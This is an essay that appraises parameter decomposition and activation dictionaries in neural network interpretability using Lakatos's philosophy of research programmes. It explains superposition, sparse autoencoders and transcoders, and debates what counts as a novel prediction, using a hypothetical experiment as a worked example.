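# A Lakatosian appraisal of parameter decomposition in neural network interpretability

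## Two ways to take a neural network apart

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained neural network's weights into parts. The hope is that each part is one of the network's mechanisms, meaning a piece of the computation that has an identifiable job and is small enough for a person to study on its own. The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposed the first version, and the company Goodfire has since developed the approach further.

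Parameter decomposition's main competitor, the activation dictionary, is older. It describes the signals that pass through a network while it runs and leaves the weights alone. The two approaches define the parts of a network differently. Judging which is making progress, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard for research programs or any other, requires knowing what each one does to a network.

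### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results of the calculation, called activations, change with each input. The weights are arranged in matrices and the activations in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and most of the calculation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. The network applies simple nonlinear functions between these multiplications. One of the simplest is ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without nonlinear functions, the successive multiplications would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

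A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as reading from one token's vector and writing to another's. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The MLP works on each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinearity acts on the result, and a second matrix shrinks it back.

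Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and then decomposed a language model with four layers and six attention heads per layer. Its residual stream holds 768 numbers per token, which the MLPs expand to 3,072. Each layer has six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights. The rest of the model's 67 million parameters form the table that turns tokens into vectors and back. The model is tiny compared with GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and has 96 layers.

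Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such an object to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) extends the comparison, likening the weights to the program's binary code and the activations to the contents of its memory while it runs. Each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so on Olah's account nobody can understand a weight without understanding the activations on either side of it, and breaking the activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its 2026 research instead emphasizes that activations are the inputs and outputs of computations, and that reading them does not by itself explain the computations that produced them. Both positions are compatible with the analogy, since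 a programmer would want both the variables and the instructions.

### More concepts than dimensions

Many neurons, the individual entries in an activation vector, respond to several unrelated things. Reading activations one neuron at a time therefore mostly fails, though it is the obvious approach. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by using overlapping directions, one for each concept.

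Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose an activation vector has two entries and the network needs to keep track of three concepts, A, B and C. There are only two axes to hand out, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure how much of a concept a vector contains by multiplying the vector entry by entry with that concept's direction and adding up the results (the dot product). If only A is present, at strength 1, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The two negative readings are interference, meaning nonzero readings for absent concepts. A ReLU sets them to zero, so the final readings are exactly right.

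If A and B are both present at strength 1, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right concepts appear at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and leave (0, 0), which is also the vector when no concept is present. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can learn such arrangements in training without being designed to. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When features were usually present together, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the networks packed in more of them, with five features in two dimensions forming a pentagon. For three equally important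 and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle used here. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real networks.

### Splitting the activations

In the example, the first entry of the vector responds to all three concepts, so it means nothing much taken alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to find the directions instead. It takes in activation vectors from one place in a frozen model. An encoder turns each vector $z$ into a much longer list $h(z)$, one number per dictionary entry, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each nonzero number by that entry's direction and adds up the results to get $\hat z$, a reconstruction of the vector. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse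 Autoencoders*, give the basic training loss as

$$\|z-\hat z\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|h(z)\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions and the second penalizes using many entries, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

The two entries of the vector (−1, 1.73) are not informative. A dictionary containing A, B and C encodes the vector as (0, 2, 0), meaning two units of B, and 2 × B gives back the original. The encoding has three numbers instead of two, but only one is active, and it has a meaning. This example was constructed with the right directions known beforehand. Real models come with no labels to check a dictionary against, which Shu and colleagues name as the basic difficulty in evaluating one. Researchers do find that many entries make sense to a human reader. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from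 a one-layer transformer this way.

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the next MLP transforms it. Transcoders address this by changing the training target. A transcoder can have the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output instead of its own input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The result is a wide, sparse imitation of the MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 entries.

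Each transcoder entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which determines what it then adds to the output. This lets researchers answer some questions without running text through the model. For one entry in a transcoder of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which vocabulary tokens would activate it most strongly, and got fragments like "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". The entry evidently responds to Eastern European surnames. The direct effect of an entry on one in a later layer is also simple to compute. It is the earlier entry's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier entry's decoder direction and the later entry's encoder direction.

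*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each entry reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model. On a set of test prompts with the easy cases removed, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. Any transcoder has its own weights, so what one learns from reading them has to be checked against the original MLP before it can be taken as a fact about that MLP.

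### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition works on the original matrices. The building block in its current versions is the rank-one matrix, which is a column vector $u$ multiplied by a row vector $v^\top$. Applied to an input $x$, it computes a single number, the dot product of $v$ with $x$, and outputs that many copies of $u$. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, put this as reading along $v$ and writing along $u$. Here is a two-by-two weight matrix written as a sum of two such pieces:

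$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece reads the input's component along (1, 1), and the second reads its component along (1, −1). On the input (1, 1), the matrix outputs (4, 4). The first piece alone also outputs (4, 4), and the second outputs (0, 0) because the input has no component along (1, −1). Deleting the second piece from the network would therefore change nothing on this input. On the input (1, −1), the first piece outputs (0, 0) and the second produces the entire output.

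Ablation means deleting a part of a network, or scaling it down, to see whether the output changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses ablation to define importance. A part has causal importance 0 on an input if no amount of ablation affects the output, and causal importance 1 if the network needs it in full. In Goodfire's informal example, if some part of the weights encodes the fact that Paris is the capital of France, removing that part should do no harm on prompts unrelated to France.

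The split above is only one of infinitely many. The same matrix is also the sum of its two columns, each padded with zeros:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

These pieces are also rank-one and add up exactly, but the input (1, 1) now needs both of them. The first split would use fewer pieces per input if the network only received inputs along (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the column split would use fewer if the inputs were only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, the weights alone do not determine which split corresponds to mechanisms the model uses, so choosing one requires a further criterion. In parameter decomposition, the criterion is that as few pieces as possible should matter for any given input from the training data.

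There can also be more pieces than dimensions, which is how the approach handles superposition. In the example of A, B and C, a matrix takes a two-entry vector and produces the three readings, which then pass through a ReLU. The matrix has rank two, but it splits naturally into three rank-one pieces, one per concept. On the vector (1, 0), the pieces for B and C each contribute −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. Ablating them halfway gives −0.25 and ablating them fully gives 0, so the output after the ReLU is the same in every case. A piece can therefore be dispensable on an input because the direction it reads is absent, as with the two-by-two matrix, or because a later nonlinearity removes its output.

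### Counting parts and measuring damage

Exact matches like these do not happen in a language model, so researchers measure how much the output has changed, mostly in two ways. One is cross-entropy, which scores the model's predictions against real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, and lower is better. The 67-million-parameter model scores 2.71, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 15.

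KL divergence compares two models' predictions with each other, regardless of which token actually comes next. For an original model with probabilities $P_i$ and an altered one with $Q_i$, it is $\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/Q_i)$, which is zero only when the two agree completely. Suppose the original model gives two candidate tokens 50% each, and an altered copy gives them 90% and 10%. If the first token comes next, the altered copy scores better than the original on cross-entropy. The KL divergence between them is 0.51, which shows that the copy behaves differently.

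L0 is the number of parts active at once, usually averaged over many inputs. In the decomposition by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, it is 205 per token, out of roughly 10,000 parts in use. Switching off more parts lowers L0 but generally increases the damage, so comparisons between methods plot L0 against the damage measures.

Neither number can show whether the parts are real. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out that treating the whole network as a single part gives a perfect match at an L0 of 1 while explaining nothing, so they call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. Dictionaries have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues can correct their substitute network until its output on a given prompt is identical to the original's, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms. To check, they disturb both networks in the same way and compare the responses,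 which resembles ablating a set of weight pieces.

The two kinds of part may not exclude each other. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder, suitably rewritten, is a special case of parameter decomposition. There may also be nothing to find. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. What result would show that a dictionary direction or a piece of a weight matrix is part of the network, and not just a product of the method that found it?

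## How Lakatos judges a research program

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics, judged a series of theories by what happens as scientists revise them, rather than by a single result. His essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), distinguishes revisions that lead to unexpected facts from those that only explain facts already known.

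Lakatos was amending the view of his older colleague Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and that scientists should drop it once one does. Good scientists often keep theories that observations seem to refute. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but for almost three centuries after Copernicus nobody could detect the shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that astronomers had accepted the moving earth long before instruments became good enough to detect the shift in 1838. Logic allows this persistence because a theory yields predictions only together with further assumptions about starting conditions, disturbing influences and instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions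 is false, but not which.

A research program, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions, which the program's members do not give up when a test fails. They instead revise a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions and techniques around the hard core. Newton's hard core was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a planet departed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the laws and looked for an unseen body pulling on it.

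The negative heuristic is Lakatos's term for the rule that shields the core. The positive heuristic is a plan, usually incomplete, for building up the belt. Researchers use it to decide which simplification to remove next and where to look when a prediction fails. For example, Newton began with a single point-like planet and a fixed sun. He then let both move around their common center of gravity, added more planets, and gave the sun and planets a size. He knew that each early model was false and had a rough idea of what would replace it.

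### Bohr's atom

Lakatos used Niels Bohr's 1913 atomic theory as one of his case studies. Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as electrons orbiting a nucleus. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, an orbiting electron radiates and loses energy, so atoms should collapse. Bohr postulated that electrons in certain orbits do not radiate.

Bohr laid down five postulates, which Lakatos treats as the hard core. An electron can occupy only orbits in which its angular momentum is a whole multiple of $h/2\pi$, where $h$ is Planck's constant. It obeys ordinary mechanics while it stays in one orbit, and it emits light only when it passes to another. The light's frequency $\nu$ is given by $E=h\nu$, where $E$ is the energy the electron loses. In the atom's normal state, every electron has an angular momentum of exactly $h/2\pi$. These postulates contradict the theory of electromagnetism,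 and nothing in Bohr's plan would have removed the contradiction. Lakatos thought it rational to carry on anyway, as long as physicists kept regarding the contradiction as a problem.

The planetary analogy supplied the positive heuristic. Bohr would start with hydrogen, modeled as one electron in a circular orbit around a fixed nucleus. Then he would allow elliptical orbits, let the nucleus move, and go on to heavier atoms and molecules.

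For hydrogen, the first model gives the wavelengths $\lambda$ of the light the atom can emit:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}=R\left(\frac{1}{m^2}-\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of the orbits the electron leaves and enters, and $R$ is a constant. With $m=2$ the formula gives a series of lines that Johann Balmer had described in 1885, and with $m=3$ it gives one that physicists had known since 1908. But it also predicts series for other values of $m$. Theodore Lyman found the one for $m=1$ in 1914, and physicists found those for $m=4$ and $m=5$ in 1922 and 1924.

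There was trouble from the start, though. In 1896 Edward Pickering had found lines in the light of a star that fit the formula only if $n$ can be a half-integer, and Alfred Fowler had since produced such lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. They looked like hydrogen lines, partly because they crowd toward the same limit as Balmer's. Bohr's hydrogen atom cannot emit them. Bohr answered that they came from helium. A helium atom that has lost one electron has a single electron orbiting a nucleus of twice the charge, which multiplies the constant by four. For $m=4$ this gives

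$$4R\left(\frac{1}{4^2}-\frac{1}{n^2}\right)=R\left(\frac{1}{2^2}-\frac{1}{(n/2)^2}\right),$$

which is Balmer's formula with half-integers let in, and with the same limit. Bohr also proposed an experiment. A tube filled with helium and chlorine, and no hydrogen, should produce the lines, possibly even more strongly. It did.

Fowler accepted that the lines were helium's but pointed out that their measured wavelengths differed from the predicted ones. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, but the nucleus and the electron both move around their common center of gravity. The correct calculation therefore uses $m_e/(1+m_e/M)$ in place of the electron's mass $m_e$, where $M$ is the mass of the nucleus. The correction is smaller for the heavier helium nucleus, so the factor of four becomes about 4.0016. Fowler had to concede again. Bohr would eventually have made this correction without prompting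 from experiment, since a moving nucleus was already part of the plan.

Arnold Sommerfeld worked out the elliptical orbits in 1915. At first they gave no new energies, and therefore no new spectral lines to look for. Sommerfeld then accounted for the electron moving fast enough for relativity to change its mass, and found that single lines should split into close groups, called fine structure. Albert Michelson had seen doubled hydrogen lines in 1891, and critics had held this against Bohr's first model.

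### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A program is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. He requires new predictions at every step but confirmations only occasionally. He needs both conditions because a theory can make new predictions and have experiments refute all of them, as happened to the one that Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed in 1924.

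A new fact has to be improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. If someone sees one white swan and concludes that all swans are white, Lakatos does not count a second white swan as a new fact.

Bohr's program eventually degenerated. Measurements disagreed with its formula for the light from two-atom molecules, which contained the term $m^2$. Physicists replaced $m^2$ with $m(m+1)$ only because the new term fitted the measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, later distinguished three ways a revision can be ad hoc. It may have no new testable consequences, it may have some but none confirmed, or it may not follow from the program's own way of developing its theories. The change to $m(m+1)$ is ad hoc in at least the third way.

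Wave mechanics then replaced Bohr's program. It explained Bohr's rules for the permitted orbits and led to the experimental discovery of electron diffraction. For Lakatos, scientists have an objective reason to eliminate a program only when a rival explains its past success and goes further. He set no deadline for giving up a program, which led his friend Paul Feyerabend to object that the standard permits anything.

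A related failing is reformulation, which means restating known results in new terms without adding a testable consequence. Lakatos's example is the followers of Descartes who redescribed Newton's gravity as a kind of pushing. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be rewritten as a special case of parameter decomposition, and this may also be only a reformulation. The result may be mathematically helpful, but by Lakatos's standard it is progress only if someone derives from it a fact about networks that they would not otherwise have expected. But such verdicts can change. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules looked for decades like a speculative redescription of known facts, until it led to an account of Brownian motion in 1905.

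Lakatos admits that his histories are tidier than what happened. For instance, he includes the electron's spin in Bohr's original plan, but concedes in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. He also thought that people recognize crucial experiments as crucial only long afterward. The first paper on parameter decomposition is from January 2025, so the program is still very young for a Lakatosian verdict.

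### What makes a fact new

Bohr's theory implied Balmer's formula, which was already 28 years old. Whether this counts in the theory's favor depends on what makes a fact novel. Lakatos first counted a fact as novel only if nobody had known or expected it, then loosened this to give a theory credit for an old fact that it interprets in a new way. According to Carrier, in *On Novel Facts* (1988), Zahar saw that the looser criterion is too permissive. Any new theory changes the meaning of some of its terms, so nearly everything it implies could pass as a new interpretation.

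Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact's novelty should depend on how scientists built the theory rather than on when the fact was discovered. A fact is new for a theory if it was not part of the problem that the theory was constructed to solve. Philosophers now usually say instead that a fact is use-novel if nobody used it in building the theory. John Worrall, who developed the idea further, summarized it as the rule that "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it.

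In *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974), Alan Musgrave suggested comparing a theory with its rivals instead. On his account, a prediction is new if the best rival theory does not also imply it, regardless of when the predicted fact became known or how the theorist developed the theory.

The definitions of novelty give different results for Mercury's orbit, which slowly turns by slightly more than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it, so it was not new in time. According to Zahar, Einstein had not used it to construct the theory, so it was use-novel. Musgrave also counts it as new, because Newton's theory did not imply it. Under Lakatos's original definition, Einstein gets no credit for one of the best-known successes of general relativity, and Lakatos eventually accepted Zahar's amendment.

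Zahar and Musgrave differ on another case. Seen from the earth, planets occasionally stop and move backward for a while. Lakatos and Zahar argued that these loops follow from the simplest version of Copernicus's theory without anyone having to add them. But Ptolemy's older, earth-centered astronomy also reproduced them.

| Fact and theory | Unknown at the time | Not used to build the theory | Not implied by the rival |
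| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen series found from 1914 on, for Bohr | yes | yes | yes |
| Mercury's orbit, for Einstein | no | yes | yes |
| Backward loops of the planets, for Copernicus | no | yes | no |

Musgrave objected to Zahar that support would then depend on biography. If two scientists arrived at the same theory and had the same evidence, the theory could still be better supported for one than for the other. Carrier adds that historians often cannot recover the biography. They have traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory to the gas that escapes when metal compounds are reduced, to a theory of the states of matter, to the composition of acids, and to the weight that metals gain when heated. On each account, a different fact no longer counts as evidence for the theory.

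Worrall tried to avoid relying on scientists' biographies by asking what the program's heuristic supplies and what has to be read off from the data. If someone uses a measurement to set an adjustable number in a theory, that measurement has clearly gone into building the theory. Carrier objects that such clear cases are not very common in the history of science, but machine learning has many, because researchers set millions of adjustable numbers by minimizing a loss and state the loss in the paper. Readers can therefore tell that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error was used in building it without knowing what anyone was thinking.

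The choice between versions of a method is much less visible. If a team tries twenty settings and keeps the one whose parts are easiest to interpret, it has used interpretability to build the method, even though the loss has no term for it. This raises the old problem of biography again, because a reader has to know how the team worked to tell whether interpretability was used.

There is also a dispute about whether timing ever matters in itself. Patrick Maher's best-known argument that it can, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prediction describes, involves two people and a coin. One person sees 99 tosses and then states a theory that consists of those 99 results plus heads for toss 100. The other states the same theory before any toss, and the first 99 results come out as predicted. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about toss 100. If $T$ is the theory, $E$ the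 99 results and $O$ the statement that $E$ went into constructing $T$, then

$$P(T\mid E\ \&\ \neg O)>P(T\mid E\ \&\ O).$$

Maher argues that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence that the predictor has a reliable method. Worrall replies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that this does not show that the order of events has a scientifically significant role, and that Maher's view is a less well formulated version of Worrall's own. In *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), Worrall also calls Musgrave's 1974 argument "importantly off-beam".

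For interpretability, Maher's explanation may matter more than the dispute. A decomposition of a language model can have thousands of parts, and nobody will check them all. If researchers correctly predict what a sample of the parts will do, that is a reason to trust the method's results for the parts they haven't checked.

### Can a method predict anything?

Parameter decomposition, like training a sparse autoencoder, is a procedure, not a theory like Bohr's. It takes in a network and outputs a list of vectors, and it is neither true nor false. An obvious objection to this appraisal is that a procedure therefore can't predict anything, so Lakatos's standard does not apply.

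But people who run these procedures take the resulting vectors to be parts of the network, and this rests on claims about how networks are built. Parameter decomposition, for example, assumes that the weights are a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which matter on any given input. If this is true and the method has found the pieces, removing one should damage the behavior it is responsible for and leave unrelated behavior alone. Training the decomposition again from a different random start should also give largely the same pieces. Either prediction can fail. Activation dictionaries rest on claims about the directions in which a network represents things, and those claims have consequences too.

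Lakatos himself treats experimental techniques in this way. In another of his cases, the chemist William Prout proposed in 1815 that all atomic weights are whole numbers because all atoms are compounds of hydrogen. But chlorine had a measured weight of about 35.5. For a century, Prout's followers blamed impure samples and worked on better methods of purification. Those methods rested on the unstated and false assumption that chemical means can separate any two pure elements. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one, and the two kinds behave the same way in chemical reactions. Frederick Soddy, whose work helped to establish this, compared the careful old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

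Although the chemists' procedure was also neither true nor false, it relied on a claim about matter with consequences that turned out to be wrong. A decomposition method could fail in a similar way by giving precise, repeatable descriptions of mixtures.

The reply has limits. The claims behind a method can be true even if the method fails to find the parts, because training got stuck or the number of parts was too small. A researcher can therefore always blame the procedure and keep the claims, as a protective belt allows. Lakatos permits this but asks whether the repaired method leads to anything new. If someone uses a dictionary only as a tool, say for flagging suspicious text, and makes no claim about how the network works, Lakatos's standard doesn't apply and the tool only has to be useful.

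Many revisions to a method are purely technical, such as a change that makes training more stable. For these, Lakatos's treatment of Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic is a better guide than his treatment of Bohr, because Carnap's program was mathematical and philosophical and did not make empirical predictions. Lakatos still called it degenerating. Carnap had set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories and, in Lakatos's view, ended up with technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, his test was whether a program solves problems at least as interesting as its original one or only problems that it has itself created. Making a decomposition method train twice as fast solves a problem that exists only because of the method. This may be well worth doing, but it counts for little until the faster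 method reveals something about a network.

### Succeeding at what a method was trained to do

Accommodation means fitting a theory or method to a result that is already known or that the fitting optimizes for. Low reconstruction error in a trained dictionary or decomposition is accommodation, since training adjusts numbers until that error is low.

A decomposition that treats the whole network as one part reproduces the network perfectly. Similarly, a dictionary with one entry for every activation vector in its training data can reconstruct each vector perfectly using a single active entry, even if the network's weights are random.

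Researchers usually test dictionaries on fresh text, which rules out memorization and would expose this one. But the error on fresh text is not a new kind of fact, because it is the same quantity measured on more of the same material, like Lakatos's second white swan.

Some philosophers go further and say that a fact used in building a theory gives it no support at all. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson thought this was plainly wrong and gave a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prediction reproduces. Someone draws a ticket from an urn a thousand times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

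Howson is right about the urn because we already know that it contains tickets and that each draw is independent, so only one number is left to estimate. With a neural network, we don't yet know whether there are any separate mechanisms to estimate. Low error on fresh text supports the modest claim that the parts of a decomposition together reproduce the network's behavior on similar text, but it gives little support to the claim that each part is a mechanism.

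Reconstruction error can still be informative in two ways. First, if a method fails at its own objective after serious effort, that counts against it. Second, researchers can run the method on a network whose weights they have shuffled. If it does just as well there, its success on the real network is no evidence about what training put into the weights. If it does much worse, the difference is a finding, because the loss does not reward doing better on the real network than on the shuffled one.

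Whether a result counts as accommodation depends on the method. If training repeatedly scales down parts at random and penalizes any change in the output, it is no surprise to find later that most parts can be scaled down without much effect. The same finding would be a real success for a method trained without any ablation.

### Five questions for an experiment

The rest of the appraisal puts the same five questions to every experiment:

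1. Was the result stated beforehand?
2. Does it go beyond the training objective?
3. Would the rival program expect otherwise?
4. What was found?
5. Who checked it?

We should use a dated public record, where there is one, to decide whether a result was stated beforehand. *State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, quotes Michael Gardner's remark that lying about whether one predicted or merely accommodated a result "would be a form of scientific dishonesty akin to fabricating experimental results". Most false claims of prediction are more innocent, since people easily come to believe that they expected what they found. A paper that reports a success without a prior prediction can still describe a real discovery, but readers can't tell how many other results its authors would also have reported as successes.

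The question about the training objective is Zahar's criterion applied to machine learning. It covers whatever the loss rewards directly and anything that follows almost automatically from that. It should also cover anything the researchers say they looked at when choosing between versions of the method.

A rival program may predict the same result, predict a different one, or make no prediction about it. Musgrave gives credit in the last two cases. Carrier similarly requires a revision to explain at least one further independent fact that either contradicts the rival or lies outside its scope. However, a result counts against the rival only if it contradicts what the rival predicted, and it is easy to attribute a foolish prediction to an opponent. The best evidence of what the rival predicted is what its supporters wrote or said before the experiment.

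Whether a theoretically progressive step is also empirically progressive depends on what was found, including the failures and the size of the effect.

Lakatos has no rule about who checks a program's claims, but his case histories show why it matters. Fowler had attributed the disputed spectral lines to hydrogen and kept raising objections to Bohr's account, so his concessions are more convincing than agreement from Bohr's friends would have been. In interpretability, the people who invent a method commonly also choose the test, write the code and decide whether the parts it finds make sense.

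To see how the questions work together, suppose a team decomposes the weights of a small language model and reports three results. The decomposition uses 150 parts per token and reproduces the model's predictions with a KL divergence of 0.05. People can give a sensible label to 70 of 100 randomly sampled parts. One part is responsible for closing brackets.

The KL divergence shows that the training worked, but it gives the research program little support. Training minimized it, and users of activation dictionaries would expect a good reconstruction too.

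The labels are better evidence for the program. The loss doesn't reward parts for making sense to people, so finding readable parts goes beyond the training objective, provided the team didn't pick its settings by looking at labels. But the team didn't say beforehand how many parts would be readable, and its own members judged the labels. Dictionaries have also been producing readable entries for years, so a supporter of dictionaries could accept the whole result without changing their own program.

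For a more interesting case, suppose the team first notices that the part matters whenever the model closes a round bracket. The team then looks at which directions the part reads from and concludes that it should also close square brackets and curly braces. Before testing this, the team posts a prediction that deleting the part will at least halve the probability of the correct closing symbol for each of the three kinds of bracket, and will raise the cross-entropy on text without brackets by no more than 0.02.

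A dictionary trained on the same model has separate entries for round and square brackets. The team asks the dictionary's builders what they expect, and they answer that the model probably handles the two separately, so it should still handle square brackets after the deletion. If they had instead said that two entries can easily depend on the same weights, the prediction would still have been new relative to the dictionary, which did not imply it, but its success would not have been a problem for the dictionary's supporters.

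When the team deletes the part, the probability of the correct symbol falls from 0.80 to 0.20 for round brackets, from 0.70 to 0.30 for square brackets, and from 0.60 to 0.58 for curly braces. The cross-entropy on text without brackets rises by 0.01. So the prediction about square brackets, on which the two programs disagreed, came true, but the prediction about curly braces failed.

A second group then repeats the decomposition with its own code and five different random starts. In four runs it finds a single part for round and square brackets, and in the fifth it finds two. This supports the original result but also shows that the boundaries between parts depend somewhat on the random start, which the original team could not have seen from a single run.

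Suppose only the order of events changes. The team deletes each of 2,000 parts in turn, notices that one deletion hurts performance on both round and square brackets, and writes up that part. The probabilities are all the same. But if one part in 500 would have such a joint effect by accident, 2,000 deletions should turn up about four such parts, and the team may have found one of them. Lakatos noted that the same theories and evidence can form a progressive series in one order and a degenerating one in another. Someone like Worrall, who thinks that order doesn't matter in itself, can reach the same verdict because the team used the result to select the part.

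The team will probably respond to the failure with curly braces by revising the method rather than concluding that networks lack mechanisms. It might let parts extend over several layers, and the revised method may well find a separate part for curly braces. If that is all it finds, the team has accommodated the failure. Suppose instead that the new part also reads from the signal for line breaks, and the team predicts that deleting it will spoil the indentation of computer code, which nobody had connected with braces. If the indentation does go wrong, the revision was progressive. If the model still indents correctly, the revision, like the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, made a new prediction that turned out to be false.

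## The core assumptions of activation dictionaries and their revisions

Researchers who build activation dictionaries do not seem to have listed the assumptions they would refuse to give up, so we have to reconstruct the program's hard core from what they build and how they respond to bad results. It consists of four premises: networks represent concepts as directions in their activations, only a few concepts are present at once, there are more concepts than dimensions, and these directions are the right units for explaining what a network computes.

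### The four premises

The first premise is the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides it into two claims: a network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and the scale of a concept's vector represents its intensity. An earlier version also held that every concept occupies a single dimension. Later work refuted this. The months of the year, for instance, can lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The claim that networks represent all concepts linearly is also false for some models. Practitioners easily gave up both the single-dimension claim and the claim that all concepts are linear, because dictionaries are worth training even if only some concepts are.

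The program makes two separate assumptions about sparsity. Bricken and colleagues started from the old hypothesis that most of the things that could be present in data are absent from any given example. Training a dictionary also assumes that people find sparser descriptions easier to understand. The difference between these assumptions mattered in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that some of their dictionary entries were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often made no sense to a reader. The team added a penalty that grows with the square of an entry's frequency, and most of these entries disappeared. A commenter asked what principle justified the penalty and suggested that, if the frequent entries belonged to a concept that occupies several dimensions, the penalty might just break it up. The team agreed that this was plausible but replied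 that an ad hoc training procedure is fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about.

The third premise, superposition, was meant to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. But Bricken and colleagues found that this can happen without superposition. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to distinguish four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the network predicts perfectly there and has a one-in-three chance of being right in the others, for an average cross-entropy of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the network always has a one-in-two chance, for a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two contexts. Bricken and colleagues used this argument to reject a competing plan to train networks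 without superposition. The argument also makes neurons that respond to unrelated things weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful.

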